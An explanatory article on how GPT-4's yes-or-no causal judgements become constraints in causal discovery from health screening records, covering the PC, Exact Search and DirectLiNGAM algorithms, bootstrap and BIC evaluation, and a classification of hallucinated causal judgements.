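# Hallucination risk when a language model supplies domain knowledge for causal graphs from health screening data

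## Causal graphs from health screening data and the need for outside knowledge

Causal discovery uses a statistical algorithm to infer causes and effects from data without an experiment. It produces a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Researchers have applied it to routine health screening records, which cover very many people but don't come from controlled trials. The resulting graphs often contain arrows that no doctor would accept, so researchers usually give the algorithm knowledge from outside the data. Experts traditionally supplied this knowledge, but since about 2023 some researchers have taken it from large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. These models sometimes hallucinate, which means they present as knowledge statements that are false or that contradict the input or each other. A hallucinated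 answer about cause and effect can end up as an arrow in the graph.

### Seven measurements and their arrows

Takayama, Okuda and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Large Language Models in Causal Discovery*, worked with 123,151 screening records of workers at engineering and construction contractors. Each record holds seven numbers:

- age
- body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres
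- waist circumference
- systolic blood pressure (SBP), the peak pressure as the heart contracts
- diastolic blood pressure (DBP), the lowest pressure between beats
- low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls
- HbA1c, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that has glucose attached to it

Haemoglobin picks up glucose slowly, so HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months. Doctors use it to diagnose and monitor diabetes.

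An arrow from BMI to SBP means that a change in BMI would change SBP even if every other variable in the graph were held fixed. This is the direct effect, and the total effect also includes every indirect route. In an invented example with all variables measured in standard deviations, age affects BMI with strength 0.2, BMI affects SBP with strength 0.4, and age also affects SBP directly with strength 0.3. The route through BMI contributes 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the total effect of age on SBP is 0.3 + 0.08 = 0.38. BMI is a mediator here, a variable on the way from cause to effect.

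If the question is instead how BMI affects SBP, age is a confounder, meaning a common cause of both. Because age raises both, heavier people would tend to have higher blood pressure even if weight had no effect on it. An analyst therefore has to adjust for age, for instance by comparing people of the same age. The graph shows which variables to adjust for. *Reflection on modern methods* (Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual rule, called the backdoor criterion. The chosen variables must block every non-causal path between cause and effect, and must not include anything the cause affects. Adjusting for a mediator, for example, would remove part of the effect being studied.

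The other use is choosing what an intervention should target. A weight-loss programme will lower blood pressure only if an arrow, or a chain of arrows, runs from BMI to SBP. If the arrow runs the other way, the programme may still be good for people, but it will not change their blood pressure.

### Why the numbers leave the direction open

The correlation between BMI and systolic blood pressure is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself show whether the causal arrow should run from BMI to blood pressure or the reverse.

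A third variable helps only sometimes. Suppose HbA1c, BMI and SBP are all correlated with one another, but the correlation between HbA1c and SBP disappears among people with the same BMI. Three graphs predict this pattern: HbA1c → BMI → SBP, the reversed chain SBP → BMI → HbA1c, and the fork HbA1c ← BMI → SBP. Graphs that imply the same set of independences are called Markov equivalent, and independence tests cannot distinguish them, however many records are available. Wan, Lu and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of learning such graphs in their 2025 survey, *Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*. Independence tests can distinguish only the arrangement HbA1c → BMI ← SBP, in which HbA1c and SBP are independent but become related when the analyst holds BMI fixed. A variable where two arrows meet, as BMI is here, is called a collider.

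### Three algorithms

Takayama and colleagues ran three algorithms on their data. All three assume that the true graph has no loops and no hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that affect two of the recorded ones. The second is a strong assumption for screening data, because smoking, diet, exercise and medication are not among the seven variables and each plausibly affects several of them.

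The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a line between every pair of variables. It removes the line between any two variables that are independent, then tests the remaining pairs again with one other variable held fixed, then with two, and so on. For example, it removes the line between HbA1c and SBP if they are independent once BMI is held fixed. The algorithm next looks for colliders, the one pattern that reveals direction, and draws their arrowheads. It then adds arrowheads wherever the opposite direction would create a loop or a new collider, and leaves the remaining lines undirected. PC also assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from two effects that happen to cancel out.

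Exact Search looks for the graph with the best score, where the score rewards fit to the data and penalises each arrow. Seven variables allow more than 1.1 billion loop-free graphs, so the algorithm does not check them all. Instead, it adds one variable at a time and chooses each new variable's best-scoring causes from those already added. Each possible order of adding them is a route through the 128 subsets of the seven variables, and A*, a search method also used in route planning, finds the best route without trying every one. The search is exact only in that it finds the best-scoring graph. Under the usual score, which assumes linear effects and Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, Markov equivalent graphs score the same. Exact Search still returns a single graph with every arrowhead drawn, so some of those arrowheads have no support in the data.

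DirectLiNGAM can identify more causal directions because it makes stronger assumptions. It uses a linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM), in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus a non-Gaussian noise term. For example, if age drives SBP, regressing SBP on age leaves a residual that is independent of age. Regressing age on SBP leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with SBP but still dependent on it, because both contain some of the same noise. If the noise were Gaussian, zero correlation would imply independence, so the residual would be independent of the predictor in both regressions and the method could not tell which direction was causal.

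Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues (2011), in *DirectLiNGAM*, built the algorithm on this asymmetry. It proceeds as follows:

1. Regress every other variable on each candidate in turn, and pick the candidate that is independent of all the residuals. Nothing else in the graph causes it, so it comes first in the causal order.
2. Subtract its effect from the remaining variables.
3. Repeat with what is left until every variable has a place in the order.
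4. Regress each variable on those before it to obtain the strengths of the arrows.

Shimizu and colleagues proved that this yields the right order in as many steps as there are variables, if the data strictly follow the model and the sample is infinite. On real data, no candidate passes perfectly. *Redefining the Shortest Path Problem Formulation of the Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model* (2024) describes the algorithm as choosing the variable that comes closest to independence. A wrong first choice affects the later ones because the algorithm subtracts that variable's effect from all the others. Users can check part of the model beforehand. *Causal Impact of Hemoglobin Levels on Global Quality of Life*, a 2026 study of cancer patients, tested whether its continuous variables were Gaussian. Such a test does not detect hidden confounders.

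### What bootstrap probability measures

Analysts use the bootstrap to check how much a result depends on which records happened to be sampled. They draw N records at random from the original N, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some records can appear more than once and others not at all. They run the algorithm on this new dataset and repeat the procedure many times (1,000 in Takayama and colleagues' study). The bootstrap probability of an arrow is the share of these datasets for which the algorithm's graph includes it.

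An arrow's bootstrap frequency measures how stable the algorithm's output is, not the probability that the arrow is real. In *Causal relations of health indices inferred statistically using the DirectLiNGAM algorithm*, Kotoku, Oyama and colleagues (2020) analysed eleven measurements from 588,060 health checkups in Osaka prefecture, looking most closely at the 131,036 women in their seventies. DirectLiNGAM returned the same complete causal order in 958 of 1,000 resampled datasets, with systolic pressure ahead of BMI. ICA-LiNGAM, an older algorithm for the same model, returned a single different order in 999 of 1,000, with BMI ahead of systolic pressure. At least one of these orders is wrong. An algorithm whose assumptions fail can return the same wrong order in nearly every resample.

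Getting a stable order takes a lot of data. When Kotoku and colleagues cut the group to about 20,000 records, the leading order appeared only about 400 times in 1,000, and they concluded that their analysis needed more than 30,000 records.

### Arrows into age

Takayama and colleagues deliberately tried a much smaller sample of 1,000 of their records. With no outside knowledge, DirectLiNGAM drew arrows into age, including one from HbA1c, which would mean that changing a patient's blood sugar could change their age. PC and Exact Search also drew arrows into age. The correct arrow from age to HbA1c had a bootstrap probability of only 0.327, and the one from age to BMI had a probability of 0.166.

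The researchers, however, kept redrawing this subsample until they had 1,000 records on which all three algorithms missed the arrow from age to HbA1c. The case therefore proves that the failure can happen but doesn't indicate how often it does. A similar error appears in *Solving the puzzle of quality of life in cancer*, where a LiNGAM analysis produced an arrow from a patient's cancer diagnosis to the patient's sex.

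The results for age improved when DirectLiNGAM used all 123,151 records. It drew no arrow into age and found age → HbA1c, with a small coefficient of 0.02. But the full graph also has an arrow from diastolic pressure to BMI with a bootstrap probability of 1.000, whereas the usual medical account is that weight raises pressure. The arrow from age to LDL has a bootstrap probability of 0.000, although Takayama and colleagues treat age as a cause of all six other variables. Anyone can see that blood sugar does not cause age, but spotting these last two errors takes medical knowledge because they can't be identified from the numbers alone.

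### How experts supply the knowledge

The standard remedy is to ask people who know the field. Rodrigues and colleagues held a two-and-a-half-hour workshop for 20 participants, including patients, clinicians, researchers and health service commissioners, to draw graphs for one intervention, online consultation with a doctor. They planned to start with every variable connected and go through the arrows one by one, deciding which to remove. Time ran out, so the research team filled in the missing arrows afterwards and circulated the graphs by email. The experts' graph and the one the team had drawn from the literature shared seven confounders. Six others appeared only in the team's graph, and two only in the experts'.

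Other groups have put in still more work. *Building causal models in pain research* (2025) merged three separate graphs, one drawn from the literature, one from researchers and one from people living with chronic pain. For *Urinary tract infections in children*, specialists in fields from emergency medicine to laboratory science met over multiple workshops. Most medical studies report no such work. Of the 72 causal graphs Deng and Du (2026) examined in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, only 11 came with any report of expert involvement, and 50 had no statement of the evidence for their arrows.

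The labour also grows quickly with the number of variables. "Does BMI affect SBP?" and "does SBP affect BMI?" are separate questions, so n variables require n(n − 1) questions. That is 42 for the seven screening variables, 110 for the eleven in Osaka and 2,450 for fifty. This growth is much of the reason researchers now ask a language model instead.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its score and T is a setting called temperature, which doesn't change the scores themselves. Suppose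 the only possible tokens are "yes" and "no", and "yes" scores 2 points higher. The probability of "yes" is 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.95 at T = 0.7, the temperature that Takayama and colleagues used.

Some providers let users read these probabilities, so a researcher who asks whether age affects HbA1c can record the probability of "yes" as well as the answer. This is the probability that "yes" is the next token given the preceding text, and it can change if that text changes, including any text the model has just written.

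### How researchers score a graph

Researchers judge a graph by comparing it with a reference graph drawn by experts or published in earlier work. The reference may itself contain errors. Suppose the reference has four arrows: age → BMI, age → SBP, age → HbA1c and BMI → SBP. An algorithm returns five: age → BMI, age → SBP, BMI → SBP, LDL → BMI and HbA1c → age. Three of the five match the reference.

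| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the drawn arrows that are in the reference | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Recall | Share of the reference arrows that the algorithm drew | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.67 |
| Structural Hamming distance (SHD) | Number of arrows to add, delete or reverse to reach the reference | 2 |

Higher values are better for the first three metrics, and lower values are better for SHD. None of them reflect how serious an error is, so HbA1c → age counts as one reversal, the same as a debatable arrow between waist and BMI.

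The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) can be computed without a reference graph. It equals k ln(n) − 2 ln(L), where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of records and L is the likelihood, which measures how well the fitted model accounts for the data. A lower BIC is better. Takayama and colleagues had only a partial reference for the screening data, so they reported BIC and two other measures of fit for it, and used precision, F1 and SHD only for three public datasets. They computed BIC assuming Gaussian noise, under which Markov equivalent graphs have the same BIC. A low BIC is therefore not evidence for an arrow's direction if reversing the arrow leaves the graph in the same equivalence class.

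## How a language model's answer becomes a constraint on the graph

In the procedure that Takayama and colleagues designed, the language model fills in a prior knowledge matrix, a table with one entry for each possible arrow in the graph. The statistical algorithm then draws the graph within the limits of that table. Each entry marks its arrow as forced, forbidden or unknown. A forbidden arrow is a hard constraint, so the algorithm leaves it out regardless of the data, even if the model was wrong. Algorithms differ in how strictly they enforce forced arrows.

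### Four steps

The main experiments used GPT-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the causal discovery algorithm on the data without prior knowledge, and again on 1,000 bootstrap samples.
2. For every ordered pair of variables, ask GPT-4 to explain in writing whether a change in one would affect the other.
3. Put the question and the explanation into a new prompt and ask whether the effect exists, allowing only "yes" or "no". Record the probability of "yes" five times and take the mean.
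4. Convert the means into the prior knowledge matrix and run the algorithm again on the same data.

A mean below 0.05 forbids the arrow, a mean of 0.95 or more forces it, and anything in between leaves it unknown, to be determined from the data. For example, when GPT-4 judged the screening variables without seeing any statistics, HbA1c → age had a mean of 0.000 and was forbidden, age → HbA1c had a mean of 0.986 and was forced, and age → BMI had a mean of 0.901 and was left unknown.

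Takayama and colleagues describe these thresholds as heuristic and chose them to match the usual significance levels in statistics. Only the numbers match, because a significance level of 0.05 limits how often a test finds an effect where none exists, whereas a 0.05 probability of "yes" is the chance that the model picks "yes" as its next word. That probability also depends on the temperature. A score for "yes" that is just high enough to force an arrow at their temperature of 0.7 would leave the arrow unknown at 1.

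The seven screening variables require 42 explanations and 210 yes-or-no measurements. All five measurements for a pair use the same explanation, so averaging them doesn't show whether a second explanation would have changed the answer.

Takayama and colleagues separated the explanation from the verdict because they expected this to reduce hallucination. A model that first writes out the relevant facts can base its answer on them, and a human expert can read the text afterwards. But the prompt in step 3 presents the explanation as the reply of "an expert", although GPT-4 wrote it. If the explanation contains a false statement, GPT-4 receives that statement as expert testimony when it judges the effect. The procedure does not compare the explanation with an outside source.

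### What the model sees before it answers

Takayama and colleagues tried five versions of the prompt in step 2. They differ in how much of the first run's output GPT-4 sees.

| Prompt | What GPT-4 sees from the first run |
|---|---|
| Question only | Nothing |
| Arrow list | Every arrow in the first graph |
| Bootstrap | Every arrow found in at least one bootstrap sample, with its bootstrap probability |
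| Coefficient | Every arrow in the first graph, with its estimated strength |
| Combined | Every arrow found in at least one bootstrap sample, with both numbers |

Every prompt except the question-only one uses statistical causal prompting, which shows the model the algorithm's first results before asking for its judgement. The coefficient and combined prompts work only with DirectLiNGAM, because PC and Exact Search don't estimate the strength of each arrow.

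The statistical prompts also include the first run's result for the pair in question. If the first graph has no arrow from age to HbA1c, the arrow-list prompt states that there may be "no direct impact" of a change in age on HbA1c, and GPT-4 has to judge whether this is medically plausible. To answer correctly, it has to contradict the statistical result in the prompt. An error in the first run can therefore influence the constraint that was supposed to correct it. The same data also affect the final graph twice, through the prompt and through the second run, so agreement between GPT-4 and the data is weaker evidence than if GPT-4 had answered without the results.

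### What "forced" and "forbidden" mean in each algorithm

The three algorithms interpret the matrix differently.

| Algorithm | Forbidden entry | Forced entry |
|---|---|---|
| PC | No direct arrow | A direct arrow |
| Exact Search | No direct arrow | Not available, so it counts as unknown |
| DirectLiNGAM | No path by any route | A path by some route |

Exact Search cannot accept forced arrows, so a mistaken "yes" only allows an arrow, and the score determines whether the graph includes it. But a mistaken "no" still removes a true arrow.

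DirectLiNGAM's matrix entries concern directed paths, which may run through other variables. In the documentation of LiNGAM, the software package that Takayama and colleagues used, 0 means that one variable has no directed path to another, 1 means that it has one, and −1 means that no knowledge is available. The source code uses these entries to restrict the causal order. Forcing age → HbA1c places age before HbA1c. Forbidding HbA1c → age has the same effect unless age → HbA1c is also forbidden, in which case the two entries cancel out and the order of that pair is left open.

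Once LiNGAM has ordered the variables, it regresses each one on those before it, leaving out forbidden causes. It then prunes the remaining causes with the adaptive lasso, a regression method that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, as its code shows. Pruning can therefore remove a "forced" path from the final graph, because the constraint guarantees only the order. A mistaken "yes" still does harm, because the wrong order rules out the true arrow in the opposite direction.

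The path definition also fails when both directions are forbidden, because the code removes the direct arrow each way but one variable can still affect the other through a third. The package does this by default, but it can also apply the matrix as a soft constraint.

### Direct and indirect effects

The yes-or-no question in step 3 is whether changing one variable will have "a direct or indirect impact" on the other. Takayama and colleagues included indirect effects because the variables in between may be missing from the data. For example, age may raise HbA1c by reducing insulin sensitivity, which the screening records don't include. In a graph of the seven recorded variables, that effect correctly appears as a direct arrow.

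An accurate "no" to this question suits all three algorithms, because a variable that doesn't affect another by any route has neither a path nor a direct arrow to it. A "yes" matches what a forced entry means only in DirectLiNGAM. In PC, it forces a direct arrow even if the whole effect runs through another variable in the data.

In the reference graph for a public dataset on cars, engine displacement affects horsepower and horsepower affects acceleration, but there is no direct arrow from displacement to acceleration. Under the question-only prompt, GPT-4 gave that arrow a probability of 0.996, which is high enough to force it into the graph. Takayama and colleagues suggest that the model was partly counting the indirect effect through horsepower. If so, GPT-4 was correct that displacement affects acceleration, but the constraint wrongly made the effect direct.

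The opposite mismatch is also possible because the prompts in step 2 ask only about a direct impact. An explanation might conclude that an effect is only indirect and lead to a "no" in step 3. In DirectLiNGAM, that "no" would mean that there is no path at all, direct or indirect.

### Answers that form a loop

GPT-4 judges each pair separately, so its answers can be incompatible. In the screening test, three of the five prompts produced matrices that forced both BMI → waist and waist → BMI. Each answer is understandable on its own because both variables largely reflect body fat, but a loop-free graph cannot contain both arrows. The LiNGAM code stops with an error if the matrix forces both.

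Takayama and colleagues therefore repair the matrix before running DirectLiNGAM. They delete the entry that takes part in the most loops, trying each option if several are tied, and repeat until no loops remain. If this produces more than one loop-free matrix, they run DirectLiNGAM with each and keep the one whose graph has the lowest BIC. Which of the model's contradictory answers survive therefore depends on the data, not on medical knowledge. The repair also becomes slow as variables are added, because the number of candidate matrices can be very large.

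### Results on public datasets

Takayama and colleagues tested the procedure on three public datasets:

- Auto MPG, with five measurements on 392 cars
- DWD, with six variables from 349 German weather stations
- Sachs, with 7,466 measurements of eleven proteins and lipids in human immune cells

The table gives the structural Hamming distance between each result and the reference graph, so lower numbers are better.

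| Data and algorithm | No model | Question only | Arrow list | Bootstrap | Coefficient | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG, PC | 8 | 3 | 4 | 3 | – | – |
| Auto MPG, Exact Search | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | – | – |
| Auto MPG, DirectLiNGAM | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| DWD, PC | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – | – |
| DWD, Exact Search | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | – | – |
| DWD, DirectLiNGAM | 10 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
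| Sachs, PC | 24 | 15 | 25 | 23 | – | – |
| Sachs, Exact Search | 31 | 17 | 17 | 16 | – | – |
| Sachs, DirectLiNGAM | 29 | 17 | 15 | 22 | 22 | 20 |

The question-only prompt brought the graph closer to the reference in all nine cases, and much of the gain came from removing arrows. On the Sachs data, the error rates for PC imply that it drew 26 arrows without the model, including 10 of the 19 in the reference. With the question-only constraints, it drew 12 arrows, 8 of them correct. Precision improved greatly, but the graph had two fewer correct arrows.

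The case for statistical prompting is much weaker. Of the 24 results with a statistical prompt, two are closer to the reference than the question-only result for the same data and algorithm, ten are equally close, and twelve are farther away. The best of them is DirectLiNGAM on the Sachs data, where the arrow list reduced the distance from 17 to 15. This example supports Takayama and colleagues' conclusion that statistical prompting can further improve the graph, but they also note that the question-only prompt performed consistently well.

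PC on the Sachs data is the clearest failure. The distance fell from 24 to 15 with the question-only prompt, but it was 25 with the arrow list and 23 with bootstrap probabilities. The prior knowledge matrices suggest a reason. With the question-only prompt, GPT-4 forced or left open about a tenth of the arrows that are absent from the reference graph. With the arrow list, it forced or left open more than half of them, so the constraints excluded far fewer false arrows. Takayama and colleagues point out that a statistical algorithm partly determined the reference graph, and that PC's first result was already fairly close to it, leaving little room for improvement. This doesn't explain why the question-only prompt improved the same first result by nine.

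Some of the apparent errors may lie in the reference graphs. The original analysis of the car data left the line between weight and displacement undirected, and Takayama and colleagues chose weight → displacement, reasoning that heavy cars need larger engines. In the DirectLiNGAM experiments, GPT-4 gave this arrow a probability of 0.000 under every prompt and gave the reverse at least 0.95 under all four statistical prompts. A larger engine adds weight to a car, so the model was not clearly wrong.

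Takayama and colleagues repeated the weather test with DirectLiNGAM and the question-only prompt, using five OpenAI models: two versions of GPT-3.5, two of GPT-4 and one of GPT-4o. They tried all 25 combinations of one model to write the explanation and one to give the verdict, including the same model in both roles. The distance was 10 without a language model and between 3 and 7 with every combination. The best result came from GPT-3.5 writing the explanation and GPT-4-1106-preview judging it, and the worst from GPT-4o in both roles. Newer models had no clear advantage. But the test used one dataset with six variables, and all five models date from 2023 or 2024, so it is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

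### The screening data

Takayama and colleagues ran the health screening test on the subsample of 1,000 records for which all three algorithms had missed the edge from age to HbA1c. The records are unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them, but it could still recall general medical facts about the same variables.

The test corrected the most obvious error, which was arrows pointing into age. GPT-4 gave all six of these arrows a probability of 0.000 under every prompt, even when the prompt included a graph that contained such arrows. DirectLiNGAM's second graph, which was the same for the bootstrap and combined prompts, had no arrow into age and did have age → HbA1c. GPT-4 had not forced that arrow, since its probabilities of 0.723 and 0.176 both count as unknown. Forbidding HbA1c → age in the matrix placed age first in the order, and DirectLiNGAM then inferred age → HbA1c from the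 data.

A person could have made that correction in one line of code, by naming age in the LiNGAM function that accepts a list of variables with no causes among the others. This fills in the same six entries. Takayama and colleagues don't report a run with only this constraint, so we can't tell how much the model's other 36 answers contributed. Some of them were probably useful, since under every prompt the matrix forbids the medically doubtful arrow from diastolic pressure to BMI that DirectLiNGAM drew from the full dataset.

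Those other answers restrict the graph heavily. Applying the thresholds to the question-only probabilities gives 25 forbidden entries and 14 forced ones, before any repair of loops. Only three of the 42 entries remain unknown, all of them effects of age. The statistical prompts leave between 9 and 12 unknown. All five prompts force HbA1c → SBP, which Takayama and colleagues' partial reference neither includes nor rules out.

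They report the model's probabilities for four effects of age that medical studies support:

| Effect | Bootstrap probability without the model | Question only | Arrow list | Bootstrap | Coefficient | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age → BMI | 0.166 | 0.901 | 0.076 | 0.093 | 0.306 | 0.037 (forbidden) |
| Age → SBP | 0.550 | 0.626 | 0.302 | 0.207 | 0.235 | 0.795 |
| Age → DBP | 0.308 | 0.001 (forbidden) | 0.019 (forbidden) | 0.115 | 0.095 | 0.926 |
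| Age → HbA1c | 0.327 | 0.986 (forced) | 0.170 | 0.723 | 0.046 (forbidden) | 0.176 |

Four of the 20 values are below 0.05, and in each case the matrix would forbid an arrow that doctors accept. Only one value reaches 0.95. Two of the four low values concern diastolic pressure, where the reference is less strict because it requires age to affect at least one of the two blood pressures. However, Takayama and colleagues also treat age as a cause of all six other variables. If the count therefore includes the effects on waist and LDL, the matrix forbids 8 of 30 true effects.

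The combined prompt forbids the accepted arrow age → BMI. It produced the same graph as the bootstrap prompt, so the graph that Takayama and colleagues present as the improved result should lack this arrow.

GPT-4's probabilities for age → HbA1c closely follow the wording of the prompts. The probability was near 1 when the prompt included no statistics. It dropped to 0.170 with the arrow-list prompt and 0.046 with the coefficient prompt, which both state that there may be no direct impact because the arrow was missing from the first graph. The bootstrap prompt mentions a possible impact with a bootstrap probability of 0.327, and GPT-4 gave 0.723. The combined prompt adds that the coefficient is likely to be 0, and the probability was 0.176. Takayama and colleagues similarly explain that statistical results that don't support an effect reduce the model's confidence in it. In later simulations,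 they also found that such results can shift its confidence in true effects.

Including statistics in the prompt doesn't always make the answer worse. For age → DBP, the question-only prompt gave 0.001 and the combined prompt gave 0.926. Relying on GPT-4's medical knowledge alone would have forbidden a true effect.

### Why a lower BIC does not show that the arrows are right

All five prompts improved the BIC on the screening subsample, from 124.3 without prior knowledge to 103.6 with the question-only prompt, 103.5 with the coefficient prompt and 89.7 with each of the other three. Takayama and colleagues take this as a sign that statistical prompting can help find more adequate models.

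With 1,000 records, the BIC penalty for each parameter, ln(n), is 6.908. The reported values are almost exactly 18, 15 and 13 times this number:

| | Reported BIC | Nearest multiple of ln(1000) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 124.332 | 18 × 6.908 = 124.34 |
| Question only | 103.581 | 15 × 6.908 = 103.62 |
| Coefficient | 103.506 | 15 × 6.908 = 103.62 |
| Arrow list | 89.738 | 13 × 6.908 = 89.80 |
| Bootstrap and combined | 89.740 | 13 × 6.908 = 89.80 |

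The differences are all about 0.1 or less. An ordinary likelihood term for 1,000 records of seven variables would be in the thousands, so the fit term in these figures seems to be on a much smaller scale and contributes almost nothing. Each arrow adds one parameter, and the improvement is what one would expect from removing three or five parameters. DirectLiNGAM shows the same pattern on the weather data, where its BIC fell from 99.53 to 52.67 with the question-only prompt. These values are very close to 17 and 9 times ln(349).

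A constraint that forbids arrows will usually lower a figure like this, whether or not the arrows were true. Takayama and colleagues also report two measures that put more weight on fit, and both became slightly worse under all five prompts. The comparative fit index (CFI), which is near 1 for a good model, fell from 1.002 to between 0.986 and 0.999. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which is 0 for a perfect fit, rose from 0.000 to between 0.018 and 0.057. These values are still good by the usual standards, so the smaller graphs fit the data adequately, but no better than the first graph did.

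The repair procedure selects the matrix with the lowest BIC whenever loops leave a choice, so BIC is not an independent check on DirectLiNGAM's results either. BIC also doesn't distinguish a helpful constraint from a harmful one. The question-only prompt forced the accepted arrow from age to HbA1c and the coefficient prompt forbade it, yet the two BIC values differ by less than 0.1.

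## What counts as a hallucinated causal judgement

With the question-only prompt, GPT-4 put the probability that age affects diastolic pressure at 0.001, which rules out an arrow that doctors accept. Here, a causal judgement counts as hallucinated only if the model presents it as knowledge and it either conflicts with the best available evidence or contradicts the prompt or the model's own reasoning. Other wrong answers don't count as hallucinations, because different kinds of error need different remedies.

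It is hard to tell when a one-word answer is presented as knowledge. The prompt that Takayama and colleagues used allowed only "yes" or "no", so GPT-4 couldn't answer "I don't know". The probability of "yes" is a practical test. For the effect of age on waist circumference it was 0.353, so the arrow stayed unknown in the matrix and the answer wasn't a firm claim. For the effect of age on LDL cholesterol it was 0.002, which is a firm "no", and a firm "no" can be a hallucination just as a firm "yes" can.

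### False about the world or inconsistent with the text

Earlier research on hallucination dealt largely with tasks such as summarising a given text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness, which it takes to mean consistency with the source text. That definition doesn't suit a model that supplies medical knowledge from memory, because there is no source text to compare its answer with.

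*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or can't be verified against them. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, from information in the prompt, or from another part of the model's own output. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses this division, and *HAD* (2025) uses it to define hallucination as output that looks credible but is factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context. Researchers have not agreed on a single scheme, however, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several that overlap.

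Most of the subtypes that Huang and colleagues list have a counterpart in causal judgements. The examples below are invented.

| Subtype | Kind | Example in a causal judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Relation error | Factuality | "A change in HbA1c changes a person's age" |
| Unverifiable claim | Factuality | An explanation cites a clinical trial that never took place |
| Overclaim | Factuality | An explanation presents a disputed effect as settled |
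| Instruction inconsistency | Faithfulness | The model replies "possibly" when the prompt allows only "yes" or "no" |
| Context inconsistency | Faithfulness | The prompt gives a bootstrap probability of 0.327 and the explanation calls it 0.9 |
| Logical inconsistency | Faithfulness | The explanation supports an effect and the verdict is "no" |

Takayama and colleagues reported an apparent logical inconsistency. In a simulation, they told GPT-4 that the estimated effect of age on HbA1c was 1.25, and then that it was 1.30. Both times GPT-4 wrote that the effect was biologically plausible, and the researchers found no critical medical errors in either text. But the probability of "yes" was 0.0493 after the first explanation and 0.9833 after the second, so the arrow from age to HbA1c would be forbidden in the first case and required in the second. In the first explanation, GPT-4 was more cautious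 about the size of the effect but still concluded that the result was consistent with what is known about ageing, which a verdict of "no" contradicts.

GPT-4 broke the instructions less often. In about 80 of the 1,650 judgements that Takayama and colleagues examined, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" added up to less than 0.95, so GPT-4 gave other replies a combined probability of more than 0.05.

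When the prompt includes the algorithm's first graph, the language model's task is to judge that graph, so disagreeing with it is not a faithfulness error. Accepting an arrow from HbA1c to age is a factual error even though the arrow is in the graph, because HbA1c does not affect age.

### Errors of other kinds

When experts disagree about a causal question, neither "yes" nor "no" conflicts with an established fact. Takayama and colleagues acknowledge that the causal relationships are not fully settled for every pair of their screening variables. A model can still be wrong by overclaiming, but if the prompt rules out "unknown" as an answer, the prompt is partly to blame.

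Errors inherited from the training text are harder to classify. Huang and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehood" for a misconception that a model repeats because it was common in that text. Their example is the claim that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb, when he improved on existing designs. They list such falsehoods among the sources of hallucination, which makes sense when better evidence is available. But if the research literature itself is mistaken, and an expert who had read it would give the same wrong answer, the model's answer is an honest error under the definition used here.

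Blood pressure is a possible example. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Age-related changes in the risk of high blood pressure*, note that earlier studies reported a linear rise in systolic pressure with age in both sexes. In their own data from southern China, women's risk of high systolic pressure rose faster between 35 and 55 than at later ages. If they are right, a model that described a linear rise in women would be wrong even though its answer matched the earlier studies, so checking the answer against those studies would not reveal the error.

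*Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) separates hallucination from factuality errors, which it attributes to a model's failure to learn or use factual knowledge accurately. Someone who receives only a "yes" can't tell whether the model never learned the fact, failed to recall it or made something up, so classifying the answer by its content is more practical. The paper's distinction may still be useful to people who build models.

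An answer can also be correct for the question asked but wrong for the use researchers make of it. GPT-4's "yes" to an effect of engine displacement on acceleration may have been such an answer. Researchers would have to show that an answer like this was false as a reply to the actual prompt before calling it a hallucination.

### Five forms of wrong judgement

Wrong judgements also differ in how they misstate the relationship between two variables.

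| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented effect | A weather station's latitude changes its longitude |
| Reversed effect | HbA1c changes age |
| Indirect effect reported as direct | Displacement changes acceleration even with horsepower held fixed |
| Missed effect | Age has no effect on HbA1c |
| Right answer with a false explanation | Age raises HbA1c because haemoglobin collects glucose over a whole lifetime |

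Invented effects are easy to recognise in the weather data, where some pairs of variables clearly can't affect each other. For example, GPT-4 gave an effect of latitude on longitude a probability of 0.000 under every prompt. It is much harder to prove that an effect is invented in screening data, because nearly all the variables describe the same body and an indirect causal path between two of them is usually conceivable. Reversed and indirect effects are easy mistakes to make because the two variables really are related.

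The prior knowledge matrix does not show when a right answer comes with a false explanation. The explanation in the table is false because the body replaces its red blood cells, and the haemoglobin in them, every few months. The arrow from age to HbA1c would still be correct, but the explanation would mislead a reader who relied on it, and the same misconception could produce a wrong answer about another pair.

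### Hard cases in screening data

The following probabilities are GPT-4's answers for the subsample of 1,000 screening records. The last column gives the lowest and highest values across the four prompts that included statistical results.

| Judgement | Question only | With statistics |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c → age | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BMI → waist | 1.000 | 0.999–1.000 |
| Waist → BMI | 0.994 | 0.003–0.998 |
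| Systolic → diastolic | 0.993 | 0.050–0.985 |
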